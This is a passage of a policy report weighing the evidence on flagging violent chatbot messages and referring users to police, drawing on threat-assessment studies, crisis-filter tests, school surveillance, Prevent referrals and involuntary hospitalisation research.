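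In every study, researchers filled in the TRAP-18 checklist after the violence had happened, so hindsight may have raised the attackers' scores. They relied mostly on news reports and other public sources, and in one study this left half the items blank for the average case. None of the studies measured how often TRAP-18 would wrongly flag people in a real caseload.

Comparing attackers with people whom the police stopped creates a different problem. In a study of 111 lone-actor terrorists, investigators could detect preparation in 93 per cent of the foiled cases and 72 per cent of the completed ones. The rate was presumably higher in foiled cases because preparation gave the police something to find, not because it made an attack less likely.

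Even so, the studies give some guidance on which warning signs to take most seriously. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, which Meloy co-wrote, lists four that have separated attackers from other suspects in several studies: preparing an attack, identifying with earlier attackers or a warrior role, a burst of activity related to the target, and the belief that violence is the last resort. Neither leakage nor a direct threat is on the list. When reviewers must choose among users who all talk about violence, they might therefore learn more from what each user is doing than from how alarming the talk is. Independent researchers should test this, because Meloy is an author of most of the validation studies and may earn royalties from the checklist.

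### How often assessors agree

A dozen OpenAI employees disagreed about the Tumbler Ridge messages. Researchers usually measure such disagreement with kappa, which is 0 when assessors agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues collected the figures below, which are kappa values for individual checklist items, but the German study used a closely related statistic.

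| Tool | Assessors | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP-18 | Two experts | 22 attackers | 0.90 |
| TRAP-18 | A researcher and a graduate student | 58 extremists | 0.76 |
| ERG22+, a guide for extremist offenders | Two experienced researchers | 50 offenders | 0.93 |
| ERG22+ | 33 trained practitioners | 2 offenders | 0.47 and 0.59 |
| *Der Screener – Islamismus*, a German checklist | Eight practitioners | 6 case summaries | 0.80 |

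The 33 practitioners are probably the best comparison for a company's review team, since they would use the guide in their ordinary work. On the first offender, the experienced practitioners reached 0.55 and the others only 0.29. Two cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and the German result shows that practitioners can agree fairly well, at least when working from a written summary and a list of 13 items.

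Reviewers can also agree with one another and still be wrong. None of the studies in the review tested whether an assessor's final rating of low, moderate or high risk predicted violence, although most of the tools are designed to produce that rating. Research on psychiatric patients suggests that scores could help reviewers. Buchanan cites evidence that clinicians judge more accurately from test scores than from the information behind the scores, perhaps because the amount of information overwhelms them. A reviewer reading six months of someone's chats could have the same difficulty.

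### Filtering messages for crises

The most detailed tests on chat text mainly concern dangers to the user. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that the health technology company Verily built to detect mental health crises. They had language models write 1,800 messages, half of which described crises. Only 100 of the 900 crisis messages were about violence towards others, while the rest covered suicide, self-harm, psychosis, abuse and similar problems.

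The filter caught 891 of the 900 crisis messages and wrongly flagged seven of the 900 others. But the two kinds of message were easy to tell apart. About 91 per cent of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, for example "I want to kill myself". The harmless ones were about matters like appointments and insurance bills, and none was a murder scene written for a story. Two clinicians who labelled the messages agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.99), which suggests that there were hardly any borderline cases.

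Nelson and colleagues then tested the filter on 794 human-written messages about suicide and self-harm from a dataset published by Nvidia. It still caught 98 per cent of the crises, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.8 per cent on the simulated messages to 14.1 per cent. Using its accuracy on the simulated messages, they projected that its PPV would be 71.6 per cent if 2 per cent of messages were crises. The other PPVs here are calculated with the same formula.

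| Share of messages that are crises | PPV at the accuracy on simulated messages | PPV at the accuracy on human messages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 87% |
| 10% | 93% | 44% |
| 2% | 72% | 12% |
| 1% | 56% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 1.2% | 0.07% |

A company that tested the filter on equal numbers of crisis messages and harmless ones would get the results in the top row. If only one message in 10,000 were a crisis, about 99 of every 100 flags would be wrong, even at the better accuracy. Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for Verily, accept that the filter would produce too many false alarms to run without human review.

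They also tested a content moderation tool from OpenAI. On the simulated messages, it raised only one false alarm but missed 523 of the 900 crises, partly because OpenAI did not design it for some of the categories, such as neglect. Despite these misses, its projected PPV at 2 per cent prevalence was 89.5 per cent, higher than Verily's. On the human messages about suicide and self-harm, its sensitivity was 88 per cent and its false-positive rate was 10 per cent, so a single accuracy figure for a filter is hard to interpret without a description of the test messages.

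These tests used only single messages. Nelson and colleagues note that safety filters fail more often in longer conversations, where a reviewer would look for a threat that develops over weeks.

### An audit of real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, from users who had agreed to share them for research. The audit covered suicide and self-harm but not threats to other people. A language model acting as a judge read each conversation four times. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had not.

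In September 2025, a conversation went to the clinicians if at least one of four readings flagged it. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so the researchers required three flags out of four for the December sample.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags needed | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
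| Already caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 (16%) | 35 (51%) |

The clinicians had three-quarters fewer conversations to review, and the share that were confirmed cases tripled. The number of confirmed cases fell from 45 to 35, possibly because of the stricter rule or differences between the two months. The researchers checked the 318 September conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice and found none in which a user at risk had gone without crisis resources, such as a helpline number.

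By that measure, the change did very little harm. But the measure would understate the harm for a company deciding on referrals, because a helpline number may help a suicidal user but does nothing for the person whom another user is planning to attack. Such a company would have to count every dangerous conversation that its reviewers never saw, even if the chatbot had replied well.

Clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random, without knowing which ones the judge had flagged. They found six that involved suicide or self-harm, and under the stricter rule the judge had flagged all six and five others. Its PPV was therefore 55 per cent, although with only 11 flags the true figure could plausibly be from about 23 to 83 per cent. The base rate was 1 per cent, which is high because people come to Ash to talk about their mental health. If the judge had the same error rates when looking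 for something that appeared in one conversation in 100,000, only about one flag in 840 would be right.

One user had invented a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for urgency, with red meaning "about to do it". Ash's classifier missed the later messages, which contained only the code, but the chatbot responded to them with crisis resources. This case favours systems that can use the whole conversation. The clinicians agreed on 97 per cent of the conversations in the two batches they read. Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

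### Two models with the same score

Developers often report a single figure called F1, which combines PPV and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) shows how much this figure can leave out. Flynt simulated 51 days of emails, chat messages and computer logs at an imaginary company and asked ten language models to find the employees who were misusing its data. The records are synthetic and concern office misconduct, so they can't show how well a model recognises violent intent, but the lesson about scoring still applies.

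Each model picked out suspicious employees, investigated them one by one, and then gave a verdict. In their verdicts on the main test, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both named the two guilty employees and one innocent man. Each had a PPV of two-thirds, a sensitivity of 100 per cent, and an F1 of 0.80.

DeepSeek investigated three people before reaching its final verdicts, while Llama investigated 41. During an earlier period when nobody was doing anything wrong, DeepSeek flagged one of 48 innocent employees and Llama flagged 39, giving baseline false-positive rates of 0.021 and 0.813. The two models had the same F1 score because Flynt calculated it from the final verdicts, by which point Llama had cleared all but one of the 39 innocent people it had investigated.

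If investigating means that software rereads some logs, the difference is mostly cost. But if an employee reads people's private conversations or an officer visits their homes, 39 people have suffered harm that the score doesn't count. A company that published only the accuracy of its referrals would hide the same harm.

One of the guilty employees had tricked the innocent man in a phone scam and then logged in to his account, so the logs made him look guilty. Eight of the ten models identified him as guilty. The other two, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, detected that he had been working normally on his own devices at the same time. A chatbot company would face a similar problem if someone typed threats in another person's name to send the police to that person's home, and the text alone might not contain evidence of the impersonation.

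### Threats, fiction and venting

Researchers have paid less attention to threats against other people. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) describes machine learning work on such language as relatively uncommon, especially in English, and proposes using open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral to detect it. A useful test for a chatbot company would need to include fiction, angry venting and real planning that all use the same violent vocabulary. Telling these apart is much harder than telling a suicidal message from a question about a bill.

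*From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), which concerns software for detecting grievances, gives the example of the word "threat". A writer can use it to say that someone threatened them, to report a threat in the news, or to condemn one. Vocabulary won't separate these uses, so the study examines whether labels change when the person or model labelling a sentence can read the whole post.

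Researchers also have to decide what to count. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gives a written definition of messages in which a user intends to harm someone else. The definition excludes fiction, role play, metaphor, past intentions and violence directed at the chatbot. These exclusions would rule out most of the screenwriters and the people who swear at Claude.

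But the same definition covers anyone who explicitly threatens violence, plans it or expresses a desire for it. A man who says he would love to punch his brother gets the same label as one who has chosen a day to do it. The definition even includes routine violence that some cultures accept, such as spanking a child. This breadth may suit a study of how people talk to chatbots, but even if a model applied the label perfectly, a reviewer would still have to separate venting from planning.

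### What the labels leave out

The studies of offenders and patients tracked what people did later, mostly through criminal records, which miss unreported violence. The chat studies measured how often software agreed with an expert's reading of the text. Verily's sensitivity of 99 per cent means the filter flagged 99 per cent of the messages that two clinicians called crises. Nelson and colleagues themselves write that clinicians detect crises "only slightly better than chance".

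Expert labels are still useful. A clinician can recognise a suicidal message without being able to predict who will attempt suicide, and a user who writes one may need help even if they would not attempt it. Threats to other people are harder to handle, because a police visit may be justified only if the user is actually dangerous.

Suppose a model flagged every sincere threat to kill and nothing else, so that every flag was correct according to the experts' labels. If the people it flagged were as dangerous as Australians convicted of threatening to kill, about one in 320 of whom killed someone in an average year, its PPV for homicide within a year would be about 0.3 per cent.

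## What other large flagging systems have produced

Three systems that have run for years have left records of what people did after a flag was raised, which tests on labelled messages don't cover. American schools use software to watch what pupils write. Technology companies report suspected child abuse images to a clearing house in the United States. In Britain, teachers, police officers and others refer people to Prevent, a government programme meant to stop them from becoming terrorists. None of these records can be used to calculate a PPV for attacks, but they show how many flags the next reviewer thought worth pursuing and what happened to some of the people flagged.

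### School monitoring software

Thousands of American schools monitor pupils' accounts and school-issued laptops around the clock, according to Newsday. Software such as Gaggle looks for signs of bullying, self-harm or violence and alerts school officials, who decide what to do.

In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle alerted officials to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. The officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, according to an Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025). More than 200 of the false alarms, about a quarter, came from homework. WUWF (2025), a public broadcaster, reports that the software also flagged photography students for nudity.

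If a third of the alerts were valid, Gaggle did much better than a violence filter realistically could on a general population. But the officials were counting anything a school might want to know about, and unhappy or bullied teenagers are common. The figure resembles the PPV a chatbot company would get by counting stalking and suicide along with attacks. Lawrence may also be unusual. The companies that sell this software don't publish their false-alarm rates, so outsiders can learn the rate only where a school district has kept its own count.

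In another district, in Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in one year, about 10 per cent of enrolment, according to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four. One pupil there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Pupils at an arts school presumably write more fiction than most, which would explain some of the difference.

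A school counsellor in the district defended even the false alarms because they let her meet pupils she might not otherwise have got to know. That view is reasonable when a flag leads to a chat with a counsellor, but the consequences can be more serious. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl's offensive joke to classmates set off her school's software. Morning Sun's *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students* reports that police arrested her. According to WUWF, a court confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and ordered a psychological evaluation.

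Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". But schools in Tennessee and Florida must tell the police when a pupil hints at violence, according to Futurism. In Florida, some alerts have led officials to send pupils for involuntary psychiatric examinations. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told the Associated Press that many children remember these examinations as traumatic.

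Pupils can also be harmed even when nobody acts on an alert. Reporters who requested records about the software accidentally received almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted pupil documents, which anyone with the link could have read. The Lawrence Journal-World reports that pupils in Lawrence have sued their district over what they call "drag-net" searches of everyone's writing. They can make that argument because a school district is part of the government. A private chatbot company would face it only if courts treated the company as the government's agent, which Yahoo's Sean Zadig fears a reporting duty would cause.

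The software's sensitivity is unknown, because nobody has published a count of pupils who hurt themselves or others without setting off an alert. Teachers say alerts have saved lives, and Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 pupils between 2018 and 2023. The EFF, a digital rights group, calls the measures behind that number "shaky" and notes that Gaggle designed them itself. To check the claim, someone would have to estimate how many of those pupils would otherwise have died.

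The main difference for a chatbot company is that a school knows who wrote the message. A teacher can find the pupil the same day, ask what he meant and watch him for the rest of the term. The company may have only an email address and a payment record, and would probably have to call the police to have someone speak to the user in person. An error rate that a school can tolerate may therefore be far too high for referring users to the police. However, the company should have fewer false alarms from homework than Gaggle, since a user who wants help with an essay on *Macbeth* usually mentions the essay.

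### Reports of child abuse images

American technology companies send suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC passes reports about users abroad to their national police, who review them again. In Germany, the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) receives and reviews these reports.

The BKA received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024. Its staff found 106,353 of them, or about 52 per cent, relevant under German criminal law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint statement by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner on child sexual abuse. The number of reports has almost quadrupled since 2020, when it was 55,635, according to a BKA chart. A parliamentary paper from the Bundestag (2025) gives 89,336 relevant reports for 2023, which is also about half of that year's total.

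These reports are not all mistakes by the companies, because an American company applies American law and may have to report a picture that is legal in Germany. A report can also be legally sound but concern someone who poses little danger. According to the German statement, many people who share such material, especially on social media, don't realise that they may be committing a crime.

Far fewer reports lead to a case. heise online's *Sexual abuse* quotes the head of the BKA as saying that his office passed about 16,000 cases to the state police from the 205,000 reports, or roughly one for every 13. Several reports about the same person may have become one case, so this doesn't mean that the police dropped 90,000 crimes. Some reports fail because the police can't find the user. About 75 per cent of leads now identify a suspect, and the BKA's head expects 95 per cent if internet providers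 have to store for three months which customer used which IP address. A report of a threat typed from a throwaway account could fail for the same reason, even if reviewers had judged the threat correctly.

According to heise online, the volume already overwhelms the BKA's staff. That supports Mike German's warning about flooding officers with reports, though the article doesn't report how many serious cases were delayed as a result.

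Finding illegal images is in some ways much easier than finding future attackers. Hash-matching finds copies of a known illegal picture, and possessing the picture is itself the crime, so reviewers don't have to predict what the owner will do. A list of known threats couldn't work the same way, because two users can type identical threats, one of them as dialogue for a film. If about half of all reports fail the next review even in this easier case, a company should expect more difficulty with threats. However, the German figures don't separate matched files from new pictures and suspicious conversations, so they can't show how often matching itself goes wrong.

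Judging new pictures depends more on context. In 2022 the New York Times described two American fathers who had photographed their young sons' genitals because a doctor needed to see them. Google's systems flagged the photographs, and the company closed the fathers' accounts and reported them. The photographs didn't show why they had been taken. The police learned the reason by investigating and cleared both men, but Google still refused to restore the accounts. In a chat, the user may well have typed the reason, which gives a reviewer a chance to dismiss the flag, though an explanation might not have changed Google's decision in these two cases.

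### How Prevent filters referrals

Referrals to Prevent come from people rather than software. In the year to March 2025, schools and other education bodies made 36 per cent of referrals and the police made 30 per cent, according to the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025). A referral is supposed to mean that someone may be susceptible to radicalisation, whether or not they have threatened anybody.

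Anderson (2025) explains in *Lessons for Prevent* that the standard rises as a case proceeds. Specialist police officers gather more information if they reasonably suspect a relevant problem, "however minor". They send the case to a Channel panel only if they have reasonable grounds to believe the person is vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism. The local authority chairs the panel, which includes police, education and health staff. The panel can adopt the case and offer help such as mentoring, which the person may refuse.

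The next table adds figures for the year to September 2025 from ASIS and from Rennolds's *'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme* (2026). It also adds ten-year totals from the Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026).

| Period | Referrals | Discussed by a panel | Adopted by a panel | Adopted and agreed to support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
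| Year to March 2024 | 6,922 | 13% | Not counted separately | 7% |
| Year to March 2025 | 8,778 | 20% | 17% | About 9% |
| Year to September 2025 | 10,293 | 21% | 18% | About 10% |
| 2015/16 to 2024/25 | More than 66,000 | 19% | Not counted separately | 9% |

The share of cases adopted has stayed near 9 per cent, after allowing for a change in how the Home Office counts adoptions. It used to count a case as adopted when the person agreed to support, and now counts it when the panel makes its decision. Only a little over half of the people adopted under the new definition agree to support, so headlines saying that adoption has more than doubled would be misleading.

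The other 91 per cent were not all false alarms. Some of them refused help, and the police continued to manage some who were too dangerous for a voluntary scheme. About half of all referrals in the year to March 2025 left the process before a panel discussion and went to another service, such as a school or a mental health team. Many of these people presumably needed help, though perhaps not from counter-terrorism officers.

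The Children's Commissioner's *Children referred to the Prevent programme* (2026) found that officials closed 79 per cent of the 4,715 referrals of children in the year to March 2025 without taking them further. They sent at least 65 per cent of the cases that came from education back to education. A head teacher who had asked for help with a frightening pupil could become responsible for him again without getting any extra help.

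Adoption doesn't show that an alarm was true, either, because panels adopt some people only to find out whether they are susceptible at all. Of the people adopted that year whose cases had since closed, 85 per cent left with no further radicalisation concerns. That figure is not a success rate, because it includes anyone who turned out never to have been at risk. A chatbot company could produce a similarly high figure by counting as a success every user it reported who did not go on to attack anyone.

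People referred by mistake have more protection than the Tennessee schoolgirl had. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), a referral doesn't give anyone a criminal record. Anderson says that taking part in Channel doesn't appear on the official checks employers make. But the police keep a referral for six years after closing it, or longer if they have a policing reason, and can share information with MI5, the domestic intelligence service. Critics of Prevent describe a lasting stigma.

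Autistic people are referred disproportionately often. Officials recorded autism in 14 per cent of referrals, while the Children's Commissioner puts its prevalence among school-age children at about 3 per cent. Autistic people may be more exposed to extremists online, or teachers may misread an intense interest in weapons or wars. The totals are consistent with both explanations, but a company should check whether its own reviewers flag autistic users' fixations more readily than other people's anger.

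### The Southport attacker's three referrals

In July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. His school had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021, and the police closed each referral before a panel could consider it.

The first referral, in December 2019, was specific. His teacher wrote that he had admitted taking a knife to his previous school ten times to "stab someone", though that school had not confirmed it. He had looked up American school shootings during a lesson and made several graphic remarks about violence. Six days later he returned to the old school with a knife in his rucksack and hit a pupil with a hockey stick, and the police arrested him. An assessor who knew about the arrest recommended that a panel consider the case, but the case officer and a supervisor closed it.

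The written criteria were only partly to blame. He had no clear ideology, and a programme designed to counter terrorist ideas handled people like him awkwardly. But in June 2019 the officials in charge of Prevent had asked panels to consider an obsession with massacres "of any kind" as a possible sign of vulnerability, and that guidance plausibly covered him. Someone had even entered his ideology in the case management system as "School Massacre Ideology". The police still missed him, despite a correct warning from someone who saw him at school.

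Prevent made a different mistake with the man who murdered the MP Sir David Amess in 2021. His school referred him in 2014, and a panel took on his case. The police commissioned seven sessions with a mentor, but he met the mentor only once and hid what he believed, and nobody arranged the rest. A company that counted his referral as a success because another agency took the case would not have learned whether anyone was safer.

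It is harder to say what better decisions would have achieved. Anderson wrote that whether they would have spared the victims "will never be known", as recorded in Hansard (2025), Parliament's official record. However, *'Fundamental failure' by police and agencies to assess risk* (Jacques, 2026) reports that the public inquiry into Southport concluded the murders could have been prevented if the killer's parents and the authorities had acted earlier.

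The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the inquiry covered the three years after Prevent closed the last referral. In 2022 he was caught on a bus with a knife. The inquiry's chair found that if officers had considered this in light of his history, they would have arrested him and then discovered ricin seeds and an al-Qaeda manual, according to V2 Radio's *Axel Rudakubana's parents could have prevented Southport attack, inquiry finds*. That is a far stronger argument than that a mentor might have changed his mind in 2019. It depends on the police finding evidence of a crime he was already committing, as police did in the case of the former girlfriend in Florida.

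The Children's Commissioner counted 187 children who had been referred three or more times between April 2016 and March 2025, and the true number may be higher, since the police delete many old records. If the Southport attacker is the only one of them to have committed murder, the rate is at most one in 187. This is far higher than the risk for an ordinary teenager, and it justifies the new rule that a senior officer must approve the closure of any repeat referral, but it would not justify treating the other 186 children as killers.

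### What a duty to report does

Companies and schools may report more than they otherwise would when the law penalizes them for not reporting. American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material once they know about it, and the government can fine those that knowingly fail to do so. There is no comparable fine for mistakenly reporting a family photograph in good faith.

As an invented example, suppose a report costs a company $10 in staff time and failing to report a real case costs it a $100,000 fine. The company saves money by reporting whenever the chance that the case is real is above 1 in 10,000. Most of the burden of the errors falls on the police who read the other 9,999 reports and the people named in them. A larger fine lowers the company's threshold further, even if its reviewers are no better at telling real cases from false ones.

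This may help explain why so many reports to Germany describe no crime, but nobody can separate the effect of the fines from the effect of differences between the two countries' laws. The pressure to report is softer in Britain. A 2015 law requires schools, councils, hospitals and other public bodies to have due regard to the need to stop people being drawn into terrorism, but a teacher doesn't face a fine for each pupil she fails to refer. Even so, FE Week reports that an independent commission blamed the duty for over-reporting, and a witness told UK Parliament that the pressure to monitor pupils causes teachers a lot of anxiety.

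A notorious miss can have a similar effect without any new law. Referrals rose by 27 per cent in the year to March 2025 and by 39 per cent in the year to September, and the Home Office suspects that publicity about Southport partly caused the rise. Referrals for a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks reached 286 between April and June 2025, then fell to 183 over the next three months. Officials think the school holidays may explain the fall. Fewer adults were watching teenagers during that time, so the fall probably doesn't mean that teenagers' interest in such violence dropped by as much.

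The share of referrals reaching a panel rose from 13 to 20 per cent in the year to March 2025, when it ought to have fallen if the new referrals had mostly been baseless. Teachers may have begun to report pupils whom they should have reported all along. But the police who filter the cases had also read about Southport, and may have passed on cases they would once have closed. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation, because it found that panels now discuss more borderline cases, with a growing risk that councils will decide them inconsistently. It also found evidence that Channel helps the people it supports, but described it as inherently difficult to prove that Prevent reduces terrorism.

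A similar duty for chatbot companies would cover many more people, and reviewers would not have met most of them. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals worldwide in three months, while Prevent received over 10,000 in a year from England and Wales alone. If a new law led chatbot companies to report as readily as British schools do, the police could not give every case the attention they gave the Florida analyst.

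### What a chat adds to a teacher's report

A teacher who refers a pupil to Prevent has often known him for years. The panel can telephone her to ask whether he has changed, whether he has friends and whether the remark about knives was out of character. A chatbot reviewer knows only what the user typed, and the user may have lied about his age, his weapons or whether the person he says he hates exists. Prevent's officers had better evidence and still made bad decisions in both of the murder cases, which is discouraging for the companies.

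But adults who know a person often know little about what he does online. Anderson says people with a duty to refer are unlikely to understand the details of that activity. The Southport attacker's computer held files showing a long preoccupation with killing and genocide, and the man who killed Amess hid his views from the one mentor he met. Someone who hides his thoughts from a mentor might type them to a chatbot. The company could then supply the evidence a school lacks, and the school could say whether the user has a history of carrying knives or is writing a horror story for his English class.

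The British government is piloting part of this. The Home Office says it is working directly with technology companies to find people at risk of engaging with illegal terrorist content and refer them to Prevent for voluntary support before they commit an offence. It has published no error rates for these pilots. Police officers would receive these referrals first, as they do all Prevent referrals, but their next step may be to call a school or a doctor.

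The Children's Commissioner would instead send children first to a local child protection team, which would bring in counter-terrorism police when necessary. Such a team might suit a 14-year-old whose chatbot messages are frightening better than a visit from armed officers, but it would need to have support to offer him. In a pilot in nine council areas, officials met every month to follow up people who had left Prevent but still posed a risk of violence or had a worrying interest in violence. They handled about 50 cases in a year.

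## Trials and natural experiments on what happens after a report

Comparing children visited by child protection teams with children visited by armed officers can't show which response does more good. Officials presumably send officers to the cases that alarm them most, so those children would probably do worse whichever response they got. To measure a response's effect, researchers need to compare similar people who received different responses for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they were. They can assign the responses at random, as in a randomised trial, or use a natural experiment, in which something close to chance decides who gets which response, such as which doctor is free when a patient arrives.

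The cost of a false alarm depends heavily on these effects.

### Involuntary hospitalisation in Pittsburgh

Police who visit someone in crisis may take them to a hospital for a psychiatric evaluation. American hospitals hold people against their will about 1.2 million times a year, by the best available estimate. In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied the effects of these holds on people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

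A case there often begins when a relative tells a county official that someone has threatened or tried to hurt themselves or someone else. If the official approves, the police take the person to an emergency department. Police officers and doctors can also start the process without the official's approval. A doctor then decides whether mental illness makes the person a danger and, if so, can have them held for up to five days. A court can extend the stay.

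A doctor must see the patient within two hours, so whoever is free next usually takes the case. A doctor at the 5th percentile of strictness hospitalises 64 per cent of the people they evaluate, compared with 93 per cent for a doctor at the 95th. Of two similar people who arrive on the same shift, one can therefore be hospitalised and the other released because different doctors happened to be free.

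The researchers studied 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65, from June 2014 to the end of 2023. They scored each patient's doctor by how often that doctor hospitalised patients, compared with colleagues at the same hospital at similar times. They left out the patient's own case so that it could not affect the score. Being evaluated by a doctor whose score was 10 percentage points higher raised a patient's chance of being hospitalised by 8.3 percentage points.

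Next they looked at what happened over the following three months. Patients of the doctor who was 10 points stricter were 0.21 points more likely to face a violent-crime charge. If strictness affects patients only through the decision to hospitalise, the extra 8.3 per cent of patients in hospital must account for the whole difference, so the researchers divided one figure by the other:

effect of hospitalisation = 0.21 / 8.3 = about 2.5 percentage points

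The study reports 2.6, presumably from dividing unrounded figures. The same calculation for deaths gives 1.0 point. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Within three months of the evaluation | Not hospitalised | Hospitalised | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent-crime charge | 3.3% | 5.9% | 2.6 (0.4 to 4.8) |
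| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.8) |

Hospitalising 100 of these people led to about one more death and two or three more people charged with violence. The ranges are wide, so the evidence that hospitalisation raised both risks is stronger than the evidence that it nearly doubled them.

The estimates apply only to borderline cases, meaning people whom some of the doctors would hospitalise and others would release. About 43 per cent of the sample fell into this group. Every doctor would presumably hospitalise a man who has loaded a gun and hears a voice telling him to shoot his mother, so the study can't show how hospitalisation affects him. One doctor decided each case, and the researchers could estimate the size of the borderline group but not identify its members. deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, wrongly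 describes the group as patients about whom two doctors disagreed.

The method depends on doctors' strictness being unrelated to their patients' danger. In support of this, the researchers found that traits such as age and previous charges helped predict who went to hospital but not how strict a doctor the patient saw. The method also depends on a strict doctor affecting patients only by hospitalising them, which nobody can test directly. This is more plausible because a different team treats patients on the ward, but a strict doctor may also be more abrupt with patients in the emergency room.

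Charges are also an imperfect measure of violence. Some of the extra charges might come from patients who hit a nurse or an officer while resisting confinement. That would still be a harm of hospitalisation, but a different one from making patients more dangerous to their families.

Losing work and housing may explain part of the harm. Earnings among borderline patients fell by $1,128 in the quarter after hospitalisation, and patients seldom had a chance to call their employers beforehand. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year, shelter use rose by 1.5 percentage points in the month after hospitalisation. Hospitalisation did not measurably increase outpatient care or the use of prescribed medication.

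### Whether the result holds elsewhere

Doctors in the Pittsburgh study hospitalised 78 per cent of the people they evaluated. A shooting at a local psychiatric hospital two years before the data begin had probably made them more cautious. Some of their borderline patients might be people whom doctors elsewhere would readily send home. Where doctors hospitalise fewer people, the borderline patients are likely to be sicker and might benefit from being hospitalised. Similarly, if a chatbot company loosened its threshold for referrals, its borderline cases would be calmer users.

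By contrast, a Danish natural experiment found that psychiatric admission reduced crime, mainly among men and people with criminal records. Landersø and Fallesen (2020), in *Psychiatric hospital admission and later crime, mental health, and labor market outcomes*, estimated the effect from variation in how full hospitals were just before a patient's first contact, since a full ward makes admission less likely. They think this was probably because patients could not commit crimes while confined. Admission also weakened patients' ties to the labour market, perhaps because it can qualify a person for welfare benefits in Denmark.

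Both studies found that hospitalisation disrupts work, but their results differ on whether it makes the public safer. Denmark's hospitals and welfare system differ from Pittsburgh's, and the Danish admissions were not necessarily forced. The American study is good evidence that detaining people in borderline cases can backfire, but weak evidence of how often it does until someone repeats the study in other counties.

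Police officers had referred 22.5 per cent of the people in the sample. These cases are especially relevant because a chatbot company's referral also goes to the police. Emanuel and colleagues found no effect on violent-crime charges in this group, but they warn in a plainer account of the study, *A Danger to Self and Others* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), that there were too few such cases to be confident that the effect is zero.

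### The police visit itself

Officers sometimes injure or kill people they were sent to check on. A list of such deaths isn't enough to estimate the risk of a referral. Researchers would also need to know how many visits ended without anyone being hurt, and what would have happened to the same people without a visit.

The Pittsburgh data allow a rough test of the effect of being taken in for an evaluation at all, usually by the police. The county officials who take the calls also vary, with some approving 73 per cent of requests for an evaluation and others 95 per cent, and chance decides which official answers. Emanuel and colleagues used that difference and found no significant effect on violent-crime charges or on deaths by suicide or overdose. But the estimates leaned towards harm and were too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. The test also excluded people whom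 the police themselves had chosen to bring in, and it did not count injuries during the journey.

Black residents make up 13.5 per cent of the county's population but about 27 per cent of the people evaluated, so if an evaluation carries the same risk for everyone, they would bear about twice their share of any harm. The study doesn't establish why they are overrepresented. They might have less access to care before a crisis, or relatives and officers might be quicker to see them as dangerous.

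Police who respond to a report may misread the behavior of a disabled user. A deaf user may not hear an order through the door, and an autistic user may react to shouting in a way that officers take for defiance. A company that knows about the disability from the chats could tell the police before they set out. Otherwise officers may arrive knowing about the violent messages but not the disability.

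### The Tarasoff rulings

For half a century, American therapists have had a duty similar to the one some people want for chatbot companies. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the student and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

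Her parents sued, and in 1974 California's Supreme Court held that therapists could have a duty to warn a patient's intended victim. In 1976 the court replaced that ruling with a broader duty to use reasonable care to protect the victim, which a therapist might meet by warning the victim, calling the police or arranging for the patient to enter hospital. The case is famous for the failure to warn her, but a referral had also failed to protect her.

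Other states passed similar laws. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* counts 37 states with such statutes, which differ in ways that resemble the changes in OpenAI's criteria. Some require an imminent danger and others a serious one. Some apply only when the patient threatens an identifiable person. Some only permit therapists to warn, while others require it. Therapists could also be held liable for giving a warning, as one psychiatrist was when a court found that he had breached confidentiality.

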